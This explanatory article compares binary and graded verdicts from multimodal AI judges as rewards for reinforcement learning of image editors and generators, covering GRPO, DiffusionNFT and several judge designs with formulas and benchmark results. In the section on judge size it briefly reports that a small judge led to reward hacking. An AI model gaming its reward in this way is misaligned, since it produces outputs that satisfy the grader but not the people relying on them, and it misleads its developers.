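# Yes-or-no and graded judgements as rewards for training image-editing and code-generating models

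## How a judge's verdict becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback trains a generative model on ratings from another AI model instead of from people. Researchers now apply it to models that edit images and to models that write code for charts, diagrams and web pages. In these cases the rater, called the *judge*, is a multimodal language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in text. The judge returns a verdict on the output of the model being trained, called the *policy*. The training software converts that verdict into a number, the *reward*, and adjusts the policy's parameters to make outputs with high rewards more likely.

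A *binary verdict* is a yes or a no on whether the output meets a stated condition. A *graded verdict* is a score on a scale with more than two levels, such as 0 to 5. Developers disagree about which makes the better reward. Their dispute is hard to follow because "binary" and "graded" can describe the question the judge answers, the resulting number, or both.

The use of AI judgements as rewards began with text. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) used a language model to judge which of two chat responses was less harmful, a job previously done by paid workers. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) then compared AI and human feedback. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on AI feedback to those of a baseline 71% of the time, against 73% for human feedback, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper estimated that AI labels cost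 less than a tenth as much as human ones. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) brought AI feedback to image generators. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a training method that compares several outputs for one prompt, which *Flow-GRPO* (2025) and DanceGRPO, from around the same time, adapted to images. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed an alternative designed for image models, and *UniWorld-V2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used it to train image editors on the scores of an off-the-shelf judge.

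### What the judge looks at

An *edit* consists of the source image, the instruction and the changed result, and the judge needs all three. For example, if the source image shows a blue car in front of a grey garage door and the instruction is "make the car red and leave the rest alone", the judge could confirm from the result alone that the car is red, but it would need the source image to check that the garage door is still the same colour.

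*UniWorld-V2* gives the judge these three items, along with a prompt that lists the requirements for any edit and those for the specific type of task, such as replacing or removing an object. Ordinary supervised training would require a finished photograph of the red car for the policy to copy, but this method needs only the source photograph and the instruction.

According to the prompts printed in the paper, the judge in the yes-or-no version should answer "Yes" if the policy edited the right object, met all the requirements and produced a result of high visual quality, and "No" otherwise. In the graded version, the judge gives a score from 0 to 5. The prompt defines 0 as the wrong object or a complete failure and 5 as an edit that satisfies everything, but it doesn't define the scores in between.

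When the policy outputs code, a computer has to run it before the judge has a picture to look at. Suppose the source is a program that draws the same street scene. The policy rewrites the program, a renderer executes the new version, and the judge receives the resulting picture along with the instruction and the picture the old program drew. Such a judge can't distinguish between two programs that draw the same picture, however different their code. Unlike an edited photograph, a program may also crash and produce no picture.

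### The question, the reading and the combination

To turn a picture into a reward, a designer must decide what to ask the judge, how to read its answer, and how to combine several answers. The designer can make each decision separately. To see how each one affects the reward, suppose the policy has painted the car a convincing red but also turned the garage door faintly pink.

The designer can ask the judge whether an edit succeeded, ask it for a score, or show it two edits and ask which is better. *Constitutional AI* used comparisons, with the two responses as options A and B. A comparison doesn't show how good either output is on its own, so both that paper and the main experiment of Lee and colleagues needed an extra stage, in which they trained a separate reward model on many comparisons to score each output. The order of presentation also influenced the judge's choice, so Lee and colleagues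 asked about every pair twice, with the order reversed, and averaged the results. A reward can also be computed without a verdict. Black and colleagues had a vision-language model describe each generated image, and used the similarity between that description and the original prompt as the reward.

The second decision arises from the way language models produce text. A model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and only then picks a token to print. The simplest reward uses the *printed score*, the number that the judge writes out. The alternative is to look at the probabilities behind it and take their weighted average, the *expected score*:

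$$s = \sum_{k=0}^{5} k \, p(k)$$

Here $p(k)$ is the probability that the judge assigns to the score $k$. Suppose the judge assigns the edit with the pink door a probability of 0.2 for a score of 2, 0.5 for a 3 and 0.3 for a 4. The most likely printed score is 3, and the expected score is 3.1. A second edit with a fainter tint might get probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The judge would most likely print a 3 again, but the expected score would be 3.3. *UniWorld-V2* then divides the expected score by five so that the reward lies between 0 and 1. Lee and colleagues had earlier used the same average with a scale from 1 to 10, in a variant of their method that has no separate reward model.

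A yes-or-no question allows the same treatment. The reward is then the *yes-probability*:

$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

The two $z$ values are the raw scores, or logits, that the judge computes for the words "yes" and "no". If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the reward is the expected score on a two-level scale. A yes-or-no question can therefore yield any reward between 0 and 1. The reward reflects the judge's confidence that the edit passes, which is different from the edit's quality. A judge may assign 99% probability to "no" for a nearly perfect edit that falls short of the stated condition.

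Early evidence from text suggests that the probabilities are worth keeping. In *Constitutional AI*, training on probabilities worked much better than training on hard labels of 0 and 1. The researchers suspected this was because the probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that answers with a probability of 70% were right about 70% of the time. The advantage depended on reading the probabilities before the judge wrote out its reasoning. By the end of its reasoning, the judge had usually named its choice, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, and the researchers got better results by limiting them to between 40% and 60%. The judge in those experiments compared chat responses, so the results do not settle the matter for images, for which *UniWorld-V2* separately compared ways of reading the judge's verdict.

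The main way to combine answers is the *checklist reward*, which is the share of several yes-or-no criteria that an output meets. *RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds one for models that generate images from text. OpenAI's o4-mini writes criteria for each prompt. The researchers query it several times, changing the order of the aspects of quality so that the lists vary, and then have it choose the ten most relevant criteria from the combined lists. The same model marks each generated image 1 or 0 on each criterion, and the reward is the average of the ten marks, so it can take eleven values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

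A checklist for the car might include whether the bodywork is red, whether the paint covers all of it, whether the number plate is still legible and whether the garage door is still grey. Partial credit comes from counting the conditions met, so the judge's sense of degree and its doubt don't affect it. Every condition also has the same weight, so the pink door removes a tenth of the reward whether it fills half the photograph or one corner.

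The table shows what the edit with the pink door could earn under five schemes. The judge's answers are invented for the illustration.

| Reward | Question to the judge | How the answer becomes a number | Possible values | Edit with the pink door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary verdict | Did the edit succeed? | Printed word, yes = 1 and no = 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Yes-probability | Did the edit succeed? | Probability of "yes" | Any from 0 to 1 | 0.35 |
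| Printed score | Rate the edit from 0 to 5 | Printed number, divided by 5 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Expected score | Rate the edit from 0 to 5 | Weighted average, divided by 5 | Any from 0 to 1 | 0.62 |
| Checklist reward | Ten yes-or-no criteria | Share of criteria met | 11 | 0.90 |

In the training methods now common, a reward matters only relative to the rewards of other outputs for the same instruction, so the checklist is not necessarily the most lenient form of reward.

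### GRPO: each output against its group

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the method that *DeepSeekMath* introduced for mathematical reasoning. For each instruction the policy produces a *rollout group*, several outputs that differ because sampling involves chance. The size varies: *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 answers to each question, and *UniWorld-V2*, with its own training method, draws 12 edits. Every output $i$ with reward $r_i$ then receives an *advantage*:

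$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

For a group of $G$ outputs, $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the $G$ rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Subtracting the group's mean corrects for the difficulty of the instruction. If the edit with the pink door earns 0.62 while its group averages 0.70, its advantage is negative and training makes such edits less likely, even though 0.62 is well above 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation puts advantages from all groups on the same scale, whether a group's rewards range from 0 to 1 or only from 0.6 to 0.7. It can also exaggerate trivial differences when a group's rewards are nearly equal, a problem that *UniWorld-V2* illustrates with the instruction to change a car to red.

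Older methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) need a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory and computation of training that network.

The advantages then enter an objective that training maximises:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)\big] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

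The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of an output under the updated policy, divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. Raising $\rho_i$ for outputs with a positive advantage, and lowering it for those with a negative one, increases $J$. The clip removes any gain from moving $\rho_i$ further than $\varepsilon$ from 1 in the favoured direction, which limits how much one batch of verdicts can change the policy. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises distance from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning.

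When the judge gives one verdict at the end, *DeepSeekMath* assigns the same advantage to every token of an answer. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that image models likewise use one value for all the steps that produce a picture. The penalty for a pink garage door therefore applies to the whole image, including the well-painted car. Training can separate the good car from the bad door only by comparing this edit with others in which the car is red and the door is grey. The formula has changed little since 2024, and *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same one in its generic recipe for this family of image models.

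### Why image models need a method of their own

GRPO requires the probability of each output. This is easy to compute for a program, because the policy writes it token by token and the product of the token probabilities is the program's exact probability. Some image generators also work token by token, including the one Feng and colleagues train with GRPO.

The editors in *UniWorld-V2* belong to a different family, the diffusion and flow models. These start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. The network never computes the probability of the finished picture, and estimating it takes a lot of computation and gives an inexact result.

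Black and colleagues got round this by treating each step of noise removal as a separate decision. In the samplers they used, every step includes a small random draw from a bell curve, whose probability is easy to calculate, and the reward arrives after the last step. Flow models raise a further difficulty because their steps involve no chance, so the same initial noise always leads to the same picture. *Flow-GRPO* adds randomness to the steps while preserving the overall distribution of images. *Flash-GRPO* (2026) calls such randomness a critical prerequisite for GRPO and holds that deterministic sampling rules out the exploration that reinforcement learning requires, which is too strong as a claim about reinforcement learning in general. Different initial noise still gives different pictures for a judge to compare, and Zheng and colleagues train successfully on deterministically sampled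 groups.

They can do so because their method, DiffusionNFT, never asks for the probability of a picture. It first maps each raw score from the judge to a value between 0 and 1:

$$r = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\text{clip}\left[\frac{r^{\text{raw}} - \text{mean}(r^{\text{raw}})}{Z},\ -1,\ 1\right]$$

The mean is again taken over the group, and $Z$ is a scaling factor, for instance the standard deviation of rewards across all instructions. An edit of average quality for its group gets 0.5. With a group mean of 0.70 and a $Z$ of 0.10, the edit with the pink door drops from 0.62 to 0.1, and any edit above 0.80 gets 1. Zheng and colleagues interpret $r$ as the probability that the picture belongs to a set of good examples. A picture with $r = 0.1$ counts as one-tenth a good example and nine-tenths a bad one, so the method can use graded rewards even though it has only two classes.

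The training itself resembles the way flow models learn in the first place. The software mixes a finished picture with noise, and the network predicts the *velocity* $v$, which is the direction that leads from one to the other. DiffusionNFT minimises this loss:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r\,\lVert v^{+} - v \rVert^2 + (1-r)\,\lVert v^{-} - v \rVert^2 \,\big]$$

$$v^{+} = (1-\beta)\,v^{\text{old}} + \beta\, v_\theta \qquad v^{-} = (1+\beta)\,v^{\text{old}} - \beta\, v_\theta$$

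In these formulas, $v^{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of the model that produced the pictures, and $v_\theta$ is the prediction of the model being trained. The number $\beta$, which is unrelated to the penalty weight in GRPO, controls how strongly each update steers the model. With $\beta = 1$, $v^{+}$ is the new prediction and $v^{-}$ is its reflection through the old one. The first term pulls the new prediction towards good pictures, while the second pushes it away from bad pictures by pulling its reflection towards them.

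At the start of training, the old and new predictions are the same, and the two terms pull in opposite directions with weights $r$ and $1-r$. The net pull is proportional to $2r - 1$, which by the mapping above is the clipped distance of the score from the group's mean, so an edit with an average score has no pull. DiffusionNFT therefore starts with something very close to GRPO's advantage, but computes it without probabilities.

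When Zheng and colleagues removed the term that pushes the model away from bad pictures, rewards collapsed almost at once. With both terms in place, their method, DiffusionNFT, raised the model's score from 0.24 to 0.98 within about 1,000 training steps on GenEval, a test of whether generated pictures contain the right objects in the right arrangement. Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 steps to reach 0.95. However, Zheng and colleagues were testing their own method, and the reward came from fixed rules instead of a judge. *UniWorld-V2* reports a test closer to the red car example, using the image editor FLUX.1 Kontext, in which DiffusionNFT again outperformed Flow-GRPO.

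## The case for graded scores

The case for graded scores starts from the fact that GRPO and DiffusionNFT compare each output with the others in its group. If every output in a group earns the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that group, even if the outputs look very different.

Most edits succeed in part. Twelve attempts at the red car might all show a red car but have different flaws, such as a pink garage door or blue paint around the windows. A strict yes-or-no judge would reject all twelve, and a lenient one would accept them all. Either way, the policy gets no signal that a faint tint on the door is better than a strong one. A graded score can rank partial successes, which lets the policy improve long before it produces a flawless edit.

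*UniWorld-V2* extends the objection to grades that a judge prints as whole numbers. The paper argues that these scores are too coarse because visual quality varies continuously, and a judge choosing among six digits will give the same digit to many edits that a person could rank. It proposes keeping the scale but reading the judge's answer more finely.

### From a printed digit to an average

The software computes the probabilities $p(k)$ of the digits 0 to 5 from the judge's logits, just as it does for "yes" and "no". Suppose the judge rated the same edit $n$ times and drew a digit at random from these probabilities each time. The score $k$ would come up about $n\,p(k)$ times, so the average rating would be about

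$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{5} k \cdot n\,p(k) = \sum_{k=0}^{5} k\,p(k),$$

which is the expected score. A single pass through the judge therefore yields the number that a long series of repeated ratings would approach.

Take two edits of the same photograph. For edit A, the judge assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the scores 3, 4 and 5. For edit B, the probabilities are 0.35, 0.6 and 0.05. The most likely digit is a 4 in both cases, but the averages differ:

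$$s_A = 3(0.2) + 4(0.5) + 5(0.3) = 4.1$$

$$s_B = 3(0.35) + 4(0.6) + 5(0.05) = 3.7$$

Drawing the printed digit at random, instead of taking the most likely one, would give edit A the higher digit in 46% of cases and edit B in 15.5%. The two would tie in 38.5%.

Dividing the expected scores by five gives rewards of 0.82 for A and 0.74 for B. If A and B were the only members of a group, GRPO would give them advantages of +1 and −1. DiffusionNFT, with a scaling factor $Z$ of 0.10, would map the rewards to 0.7 and 0.3, so training would move the model toward A and away from B. If the printed scores, both 4, were used instead, both advantages would be zero and both mapped rewards would be 0.5.

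GRPO would also assign +1 and −1 if the two rewards differed by only 0.001, which is why *UniWorld-V2* discards groups whose scores are uniformly high and almost equal. Averaging also hides the judge's uncertainty. A mediocre edit that the judge rates 3 with certainty gets the same expected score as one that it rates either 1 or 5 with equal probability.

### Agreement with human preferences

Experiments can test whether graded scores match human judgements. For *UniWorld-V2*, the researchers produced 800 edits from 200 combinations of a source image and an instruction. Annotators compared two edits of the same image and chose the better one or declared a tie. Three of the five annotators judged each pair, and at least two had to agree. If they didn't, the remaining two also judged the pair, and the researchers discarded it if overall agreement stayed below 60%.

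They then calculated how often each kind of reward ranked a pair the same way the people had. One of the six methods, UnifiedReward, is a judge that other researchers had already trained to score images. The last column of the table is reconstructed from the percentages.

| Reward | Agreement with people | Pairs, if there were 194 |
|---|---|---|
| Printed score | 60.82% | 118 |
| Printed score after reasoning | 62.37% | 121 |
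| Expected score after reasoning | 63.40% | 123 |
| UnifiedReward | 65.46% | 127 |
| Yes-probability | 67.01% | 130 |
| Expected score | 74.74% | 145 |

The paper's Appendix B doesn't give the number of pairs the annotators compared. All six percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 194, so there could have been one pair for each of the 200 combinations, with six discarded, but the total could also be a multiple of 194. With 194 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about six points either way for the expected score and nearly seven for the yes-probability, so the two ranges overlap.

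Overlapping ranges don't rule out a real difference between two methods, because all the methods ranked the same pairs. The test depends on how often two methods disagreed, and the paper gives only totals. The expected score's lead of 27 pairs over the printed score is statistically significant at the 5% level even if the two methods disagreed as often as the totals allow. Its lead of 15 pairs over the yes-probability is significant only if those two methods disagreed on fewer than 59 of the 194 pairs.

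The yes-probability also did better than the printed score, even though the yes-or-no question has only two possible answers and the graded question has several. This lead is only 12 pairs and could be luck, but it fits with the much larger gap between the two ways of reading the graded answer. Switching from the printed digit to the average gained 27 pairs, while switching from a yes-or-no question to a graded one, using probabilities for both, gained 15. How the software reads the answer therefore matters at least as much here as the number of levels on the scale.

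Ties probably explain part of this. A printed score often gives two edits the same digit, and the paper's definition of accuracy counts a tie as a miss whenever people preferred one of the edits. More of the printed score's misses may therefore come from ties than from wrong rankings. A printed yes or no would produce even more ties, since it gives the same answer whenever both edits pass or both fail. The comparison doesn't include that method, so it doesn't directly measure the binary verdict that graded scores are supposed to improve on.

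Discarding the disputed pairs also made the test easier. Pairs that annotators can't agree on are likely to be two partial successes of similar quality, and the argument for graded scores depends on such pairs.

The strangest result in the table is that asking the judge to write a short analysis before scoring raised the printed score's total by three pairs but lowered the expected score's by 22. *UniWorld-V2* attributes the drop to the judge being influenced by its own text and paying less attention to the images. *Constitutional AI* suggests another explanation, because it found that reasoning pushed the judge's probabilities towards 0 or 1. If the analysis reaches a clear conclusion, nearly all the probability falls on one digit, and the expected score is almost the same as the printed one. This is consistent with the two methods differing by only two pairs after reasoning.

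### What the editors gained

The comparison above measures agreement with people. The researchers trained all their editors on one reward, the expected score without reasoning, using 27,572 source images with instructions across nine types of task. They did not train an editor on each of the six rewards to see which became the best.

After training, FLUX.1 Kontext [Dev], an editor with openly available weights, rose from 3.71 to 4.02 on ImgEdit, a benchmark scored out of 5, just above the stronger Pro version's 4.00. On GEdit-Bench, which is scored out of 10, it rose from 6.00 to 6.74, against 6.56 for Pro. Qwen-Image-Edit [2509], a later model, had less room to improve. It rose from 4.35 to 4.48 on ImgEdit and from 7.54 to 7.76 on GEdit-Bench. The team's own editor, also called UniWorld-V2, reached 4.49 and 7.83 after training.

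The gains varied by type of edit. FLUX.1 Kontext improved by 0.82 at removing objects but only by 0.07 at adding them. Qwen-Image-Edit gained 0.51 on instructions that combine several edits, and lost a few hundredths of a point on replacing objects and changing backgrounds.

GPT-4.1 scores the ImgEdit results, so AI grades are both the training signal and much of the evidence that training worked. The researchers therefore also ran a human evaluation, in which participants preferred the trained FLUX.1 Kontext to the original for both instruction following and image quality. Participants also preferred the trained model to the Pro version overall because it followed instructions better, though Pro's images looked slightly better.

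A larger judge also helped. Qwen-Image-Edit reached 7.66 on GEdit-Bench with a judge of 7 billion parameters and 7.74 with one of 32 billion, while a judge of 3 billion led to reward hacking. These results show that an editor can learn from expected scores, but not whether it would have learned less from the yes-probability.

### EditScore

*UniWorld-V2* uses a general-purpose judge without further training. In *EditScore*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that such judges are too inaccurate for this, and that editing needs a specially trained one. They had GPT-4.1 grade edits and give reasons for each grade, then fine-tuned open models from the Qwen2.5-VL family on about 70,000 examples. Before training, they removed tasks in which even the best edit scored poorly or all the edits scored about the same.

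The resulting judge, EditScore, grades two aspects separately on a scale from 0 to 25, and writes its reasoning before each grade. *Semantic consistency* (SC) covers whether the edit follows the instruction and leaves everything else alone. *Perceptual quality* (PQ) covers realism and the absence of visible flaws. The final score is the geometric mean of the two:

$$S = \sqrt{S_{SC} \cdot S_{PQ}}$$

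The geometric mean prevents a high score on one aspect from making up for a low score on the other. An editor that returns the photograph of the blue car untouched might get 25 for quality and 0 for consistency. The ordinary average of those scores is 12.5, but the geometric mean is 0. An edit that produces a red car with a faintly pink door, graded 16 and 25, gets 20.

Finally, the software runs the judge several times on the same edit and averages the scores. Each run produces different reasoning and may arrive at a different grade, so the average approximates an expected score. Reasoning may settle the grade within a single run, so that the probabilities no longer reflect the judge's uncertainty, but that uncertainty still appears as variation between runs.

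Luo and colleagues tested their judge on 3,072 pairs of edits that experts had ranked. A single run of the version with 7 billion parameters agreed with the experts' overall preference in 65.9% of pairs, and the average of four runs agreed in 72.7%. Averaging four runs of the largest version, with 72 billion parameters, raised agreement from 70.3% to 76.3%, slightly above GPT-5 at 75.5%. Four runs of the 7-billion version were also more accurate than one run of the 32-billion version, and faster on the same hardware, processing 16.2 edits a second against 9.5.

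On this test, the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored only 43.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A judge can do worse than chance here because giving both edits the same score counts as wrong. Such ties are again a likely cause, and averaging probably helps partly by breaking them.

More levels helped up to a point. Accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter version was 60.5% with a scale from 0 to 10, 65.9% with 0 to 25, and 62.9% with 0 to 30. Reasoning also raised accuracy, from 62.1% to 65.9%. This is consistent with *UniWorld-V2*, because EditScore prints its grades and reasoning slightly improved printed scores in that paper too.

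The researchers then used several judges to train the same editor, OmniGen2, with Flow-GRPO.

| Judge used in training | GEdit-Bench | ImgEdit |
|---|---|---|
| None (original OmniGen2) | 6.28 | 3.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.22 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 6.42 | 3.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.73 | 3.66 |
| EditScore-7B, four runs | 6.68 | 3.63 |
| EditScore built on Qwen3-VL-8B, four runs | 6.89 | 3.62 |

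A small specialised judge thus did roughly as well as GPT-4.1, whose grades it was trained to imitate. A statistical test using 10,000 random resamples of the test cases confirmed that EditScore-7B produced a better editor than Qwen2.5-VL-72B on GEdit-Bench. The editor trained with the larger judge still improved on both benchmarks and came within 0.03 points of the EditScore-7B result on ImgEdit, so Luo and colleagues' own figures don't support their claim that the larger judge gives no meaningful guidance. Training with EditScore also raised the score of a different editor, FLUX.1 Kontext [Dev], from 6.15 to 6.87 on GEdit-Bench.

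One experiment suggests that a graded reward is more useful when its scores are more spread out. Researchers trained two versions of EditScore on the same edits, one with grades from GPT-4.1 and the other with grades from GPT-5. Their accuracy was almost equal, at 63.7% and 63.8%, but the GPT-4.1 version's scores had a standard deviation of 2.87, against 2.53 for the GPT-5 version. The editor trained with the GPT-4.1 version also scored higher, by 0.08 points when GPT-4.1 graded the results and by 0.07 when GPT-5 did.

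Luo and colleagues conclude that the spread of a reward can matter more than its accuracy. But the differences are small, and spread can't be the whole explanation. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so multiplying all the scores by the same factor doesn't change the advantages. A wider spread can help only if it separates edits that would otherwise score almost the same.

### EditReward

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) based the judge in *EditReward* on human grades. They collected 9,557 pairs of a source image and an instruction, and used six editors to generate 12 edits for each pair. Trained annotators graded seven of the 12 edits from 1 to 4 for instruction following and, separately, for visual quality.

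The researchers describe the result as more than 200,000 preference pairs. Seven edits form 21 possible pairs, and 21 times 9,557 is 200,697, so the preferences evidently come from comparing the individual grades. Annotators agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.67 for instruction following and 0.60 for visual quality. The lower figure suggests that people differ more about how good an edit looks than about whether it follows the instruction.

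EditReward doesn't write out a verdict. A small added network turns the judge's internal representation of the edit directly into numbers, namely an estimated score and a degree of uncertainty for each of the two aspects. Training shows the model pairs of edits and minimises

$$L = -\log P(\text{better edit} \succ \text{worse edit}),$$

where $P$ is the probability, according to the model's scores and uncertainties, that the edit people preferred is the better one. If the model gives this a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and at 0.9 it falls to 0.11.

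When two edits tie overall but one follows the instruction better and the other looks better, the pair enters the training data twice, with opposite labels. This is meant to teach the model how the two aspects trade off.

Wu and colleagues also trained a version to predict the human grades instead of the order of the edits. On GenAI-Bench, an existing test of agreement with human preferences, this version scored 49.6%, compared with 64.0% for the version trained on pairs. The grades were evidently more useful for ranking edits than as absolute measures of quality. This suits GRPO, which also uses only relative scores.

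The best version of EditReward reached 65.7% on GenAI-Bench, compared with 59.6% for GPT-5. On a new and harder benchmark that the researchers made themselves, the lead almost disappeared, at 38.4% against 37.8% for GPT-5. (The benchmark is called EditReward-Bench, as is the unrelated one that Luo and colleagues use.)

In their training experiment with EditReward, Wu and colleagues used the judge to score about 46,000 finished edits, then fine-tuned an editor called Step1X-Edit on the best 20,000, without reinforcement learning. The editor's score on the English part of GEdit-Bench rose from 6.44 to 7.09, compared with 6.78 after training on all the edits. Training on the best 10,000 gave 6.94, and training on the best 30,000 gave 6.96.

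Trying these different cut-offs required a graded score rather than a single printed yes or no. But selecting good examples from a fixed collection is easier than supplying a reward, because during selection the policy can't adapt its outputs to the judge's errors. EditReward and EditScore both make such errors, and neither project trained an editor on yes-or-no verdicts for comparison.

### A reward without a question

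Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Read It Back*, obtain a continuous reward without asking the judge anything. Their method, SpectraReward, is for models that generate pictures from text. The software shows the judge a generated picture, feeds it the original prompt one token at a time, and records the probability that the judge had assigned to each token before seeing it. The reward is the average logarithm of these probabilities:

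$$R(x, y) = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t},\, y)$$

Here $y$ is the picture and $x$ is a prompt of $T$ tokens. A picture that matches the prompt makes the prompt's words easier to predict. When the prompt asked for two cats and the picture showed five, the word "Two" accounted for most of the drop in probability.

Some words are easy to predict whatever the picture shows, but this does not distort training. Every picture in a group has the same prompt, so language alone contributes the same amount to each score, and GRPO or a similar method removes that amount when it subtracts the group's average. A weakness is that a single error counts for less in a longer prompt. If a better picture raises the probability of "red" from 0.1 to 0.6 and changes nothing else, the reward rises by 0.18 when the average covers ten tokens, but only 0.02 when it covers a hundred.

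*UniWorld-V2* compares this reward with a printed score from 1 to 5 and with the probability of "yes", which it calls VQAScore. VQA stands for visual question answering, and the name comes from a 2024 method for evaluating image generators. That method asks a model whether an image shows what a given text describes and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. *UniWorld-V2* asks whether an edit succeeded instead.

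Huang and colleagues compare models trained on each reward, which the table of agreement with people does not cover. The policy was BAGEL, a model that can both interpret and generate images. GenEval and TIIF-Bench test how closely its pictures follow a prompt.

| Reward used in training | GenEval | TIIF-Bench, short prompts | TIIF-Bench, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original BAGEL) | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
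| Printed score, 1 to 5 | 77.7 | 67.5 | 76.0 |
| Yes-probability | 83.1 | 77.4 | 78.9 |
| Prompt likelihood | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |

Training on the printed score made the model worse on all three tests. Training on the yes-probability changed the results little, and training on the likelihood of the prompt clearly improved them. The yes-probability also beat a printed grade in the test of agreement with people. A graded scale therefore does not guarantee a useful reward if the software reads only the printed digit. The researchers did not include the expected score, which did best with edits.

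The choice of judge may also have influenced the result. BAGEL achieved its prompt-likelihood figures with its own image-reading half as the judge, and it scored higher on GenEval that way than with any outside judge the researchers tried, including one with 235 billion parameters. If the same half also supplied the printed scores and the yes-probabilities, those rewards might have worked better with a judge more skilled at grading.

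This approach has a further problem with image editing, because an editing instruction describes only the change, while a text-to-image prompt describes the whole picture. The words "make the car red" would be easy to predict from a photograph of a red car even if the edit had also turned the grey garage door behind it pink.

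## The case for yes-or-no verdicts

Researchers who prefer yes-or-no verdicts agree that most edits succeed in part, but doubt that a judge can put a single number on partial success. Two people will usually give the same answer when asked whether a picture contains three cups. To rate the picture from 1 to 10, a judge has to decide which qualities count, how much each one counts and what a 7 means, and the score doesn't show those decisions. A judge can instead answer many small yes-or-no questions, which are added up to give partial credit. A developer can then read the answers and see, for example, that a picture lost marks for its cups and not for its lighting.

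*AlphaGRPO* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared an overall score with a yes-or-no question on two pictures generated from the prompt "A tree in front partially hides a bench behind it". Only one picture showed the arrangement correctly. The judge gave both pictures an overall score of 0.848 out of 1. When asked whether the tree partially hides the bench, it gave "yes" a probability of 0.914 for the correct picture and 0.592 for the incorrect one.

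This example is a single pair of pictures, and the researchers knew where the error was when they chose the question. The judge was also wrong about the incorrect picture, as its most likely printed answer was "yes", with a probability of 0.592. A strict reward of 1 or 0 would therefore have been the same for both pictures, as the overall score was. The example supports the yes-probability more than the binary verdict, and the expected score might have separated the pictures too.

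A comparison in training is more informative. For each prompt, *AlphaGRPO* has a language model write questions about content and questions about visual quality. It replaces vague adjectives with visible evidence, so that "Is the coffee hot?" becomes "Is there steam rising from the cup?". The reward is the geometric mean of the average yes-probabilities in the two groups:

$$r = \sqrt{\bar{v}_{\text{content}} \cdot \bar{v}_{\text{quality}}}$$

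With the same judge, training the BAGEL model on overall scores lowered its GenEval result from 84.0 to 81.7, while training on the questions raised it to 85.1. Both rewards improved another image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which rose from 79.8 to 82.9 with overall scores and to 86.0 with the questions. On TIIF-Bench's short prompts, however, BAGEL did about equally well with either reward.

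A yes-or-no question can be as vague as a grade. *AlphaGRPO* reports that BAGEL, when asked whether its picture of a hand holding scissors matched the prompt, approved the picture despite a misplaced shadow. It named the shadow only when told that the picture contained mistakes. Much of the benefit may therefore come from asking about something specific, whether the answer is a yes-or-no verdict or a grade.

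### A checklist for every prompt

RubricRL, the checklist reward that Feng and colleagues built for image generators, uses only yes-or-no marks. The judge, o4-mini, first receives the prompt and an editable list of eight kinds of criterion, such as the number of objects, their attributes, their positions and any lettering. It then writes up to ten criteria, leaving out the kinds that don't apply. For a prompt about a white cat playing soccer with a brown dog in a striped sweater, the criteria include exactly one white cat, exactly one brown dog, navy and white stripes on the sweater, and a dog that is kicking or dribbling the ball.

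It picks the final ten items from several such lists, six or seven for fidelity to the prompt and the rest for visual quality. This happens before training, so every picture generated for a prompt is judged against the same list.

During training, the policy generates 16 pictures for each prompt. The judge sees one picture and one criterion at a time, and gives a mark of 1 only if the picture fully satisfies the criterion. It doesn't explain its marks. The reward is the average of the marks.

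For the token-by-token generators, the software applies GRPO to only four of the 16 pictures, some with the highest rewards and the others chosen at random.

Ten annotators checked 1,000 criteria written for 100 prompts. They found 98.1% consistent with the prompt, and agreed with the judge's marks in 94.8% of cases. If the judge's mistakes were independent, it would mark all ten criteria for a picture correctly about 59% of the time. The agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the criteria the pictures met. If the pictures met 90% of the criteria, a judge that always answered "yes" would agree with people 90% of the time.

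Training on the checklist raised the GenEval score of a generator built on the language model Phi3 from 0.762 to 0.847. The best of six other rewards, CLIPScore, reached 0.809. It measures the similarity between a picture and its prompt without using questions. But when the researchers replaced o4-mini with Qwen2.5-VL-32B as the judge, the checklist reached only 0.812. Much of its lead therefore came from the stronger judge. The comparison also didn't include an overall grade from o4-mini.

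Counting was one of the judge's weak points, although "Are there three cups?" is the standard example of an easy question. It miscounted overlapping zebras, intertwined bicycles and poles beside traffic lights. The Phi3 generator still improved on GenEval's counting tasks, from 0.456 to 0.613, but a smaller generator fell slightly, from 0.250 to 0.247. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller model's poorer pictures, which make objects harder to count. Even a simple question is hard to answer about a confusing picture, and the generators that need the most training tend to produce the most confusing pictures.

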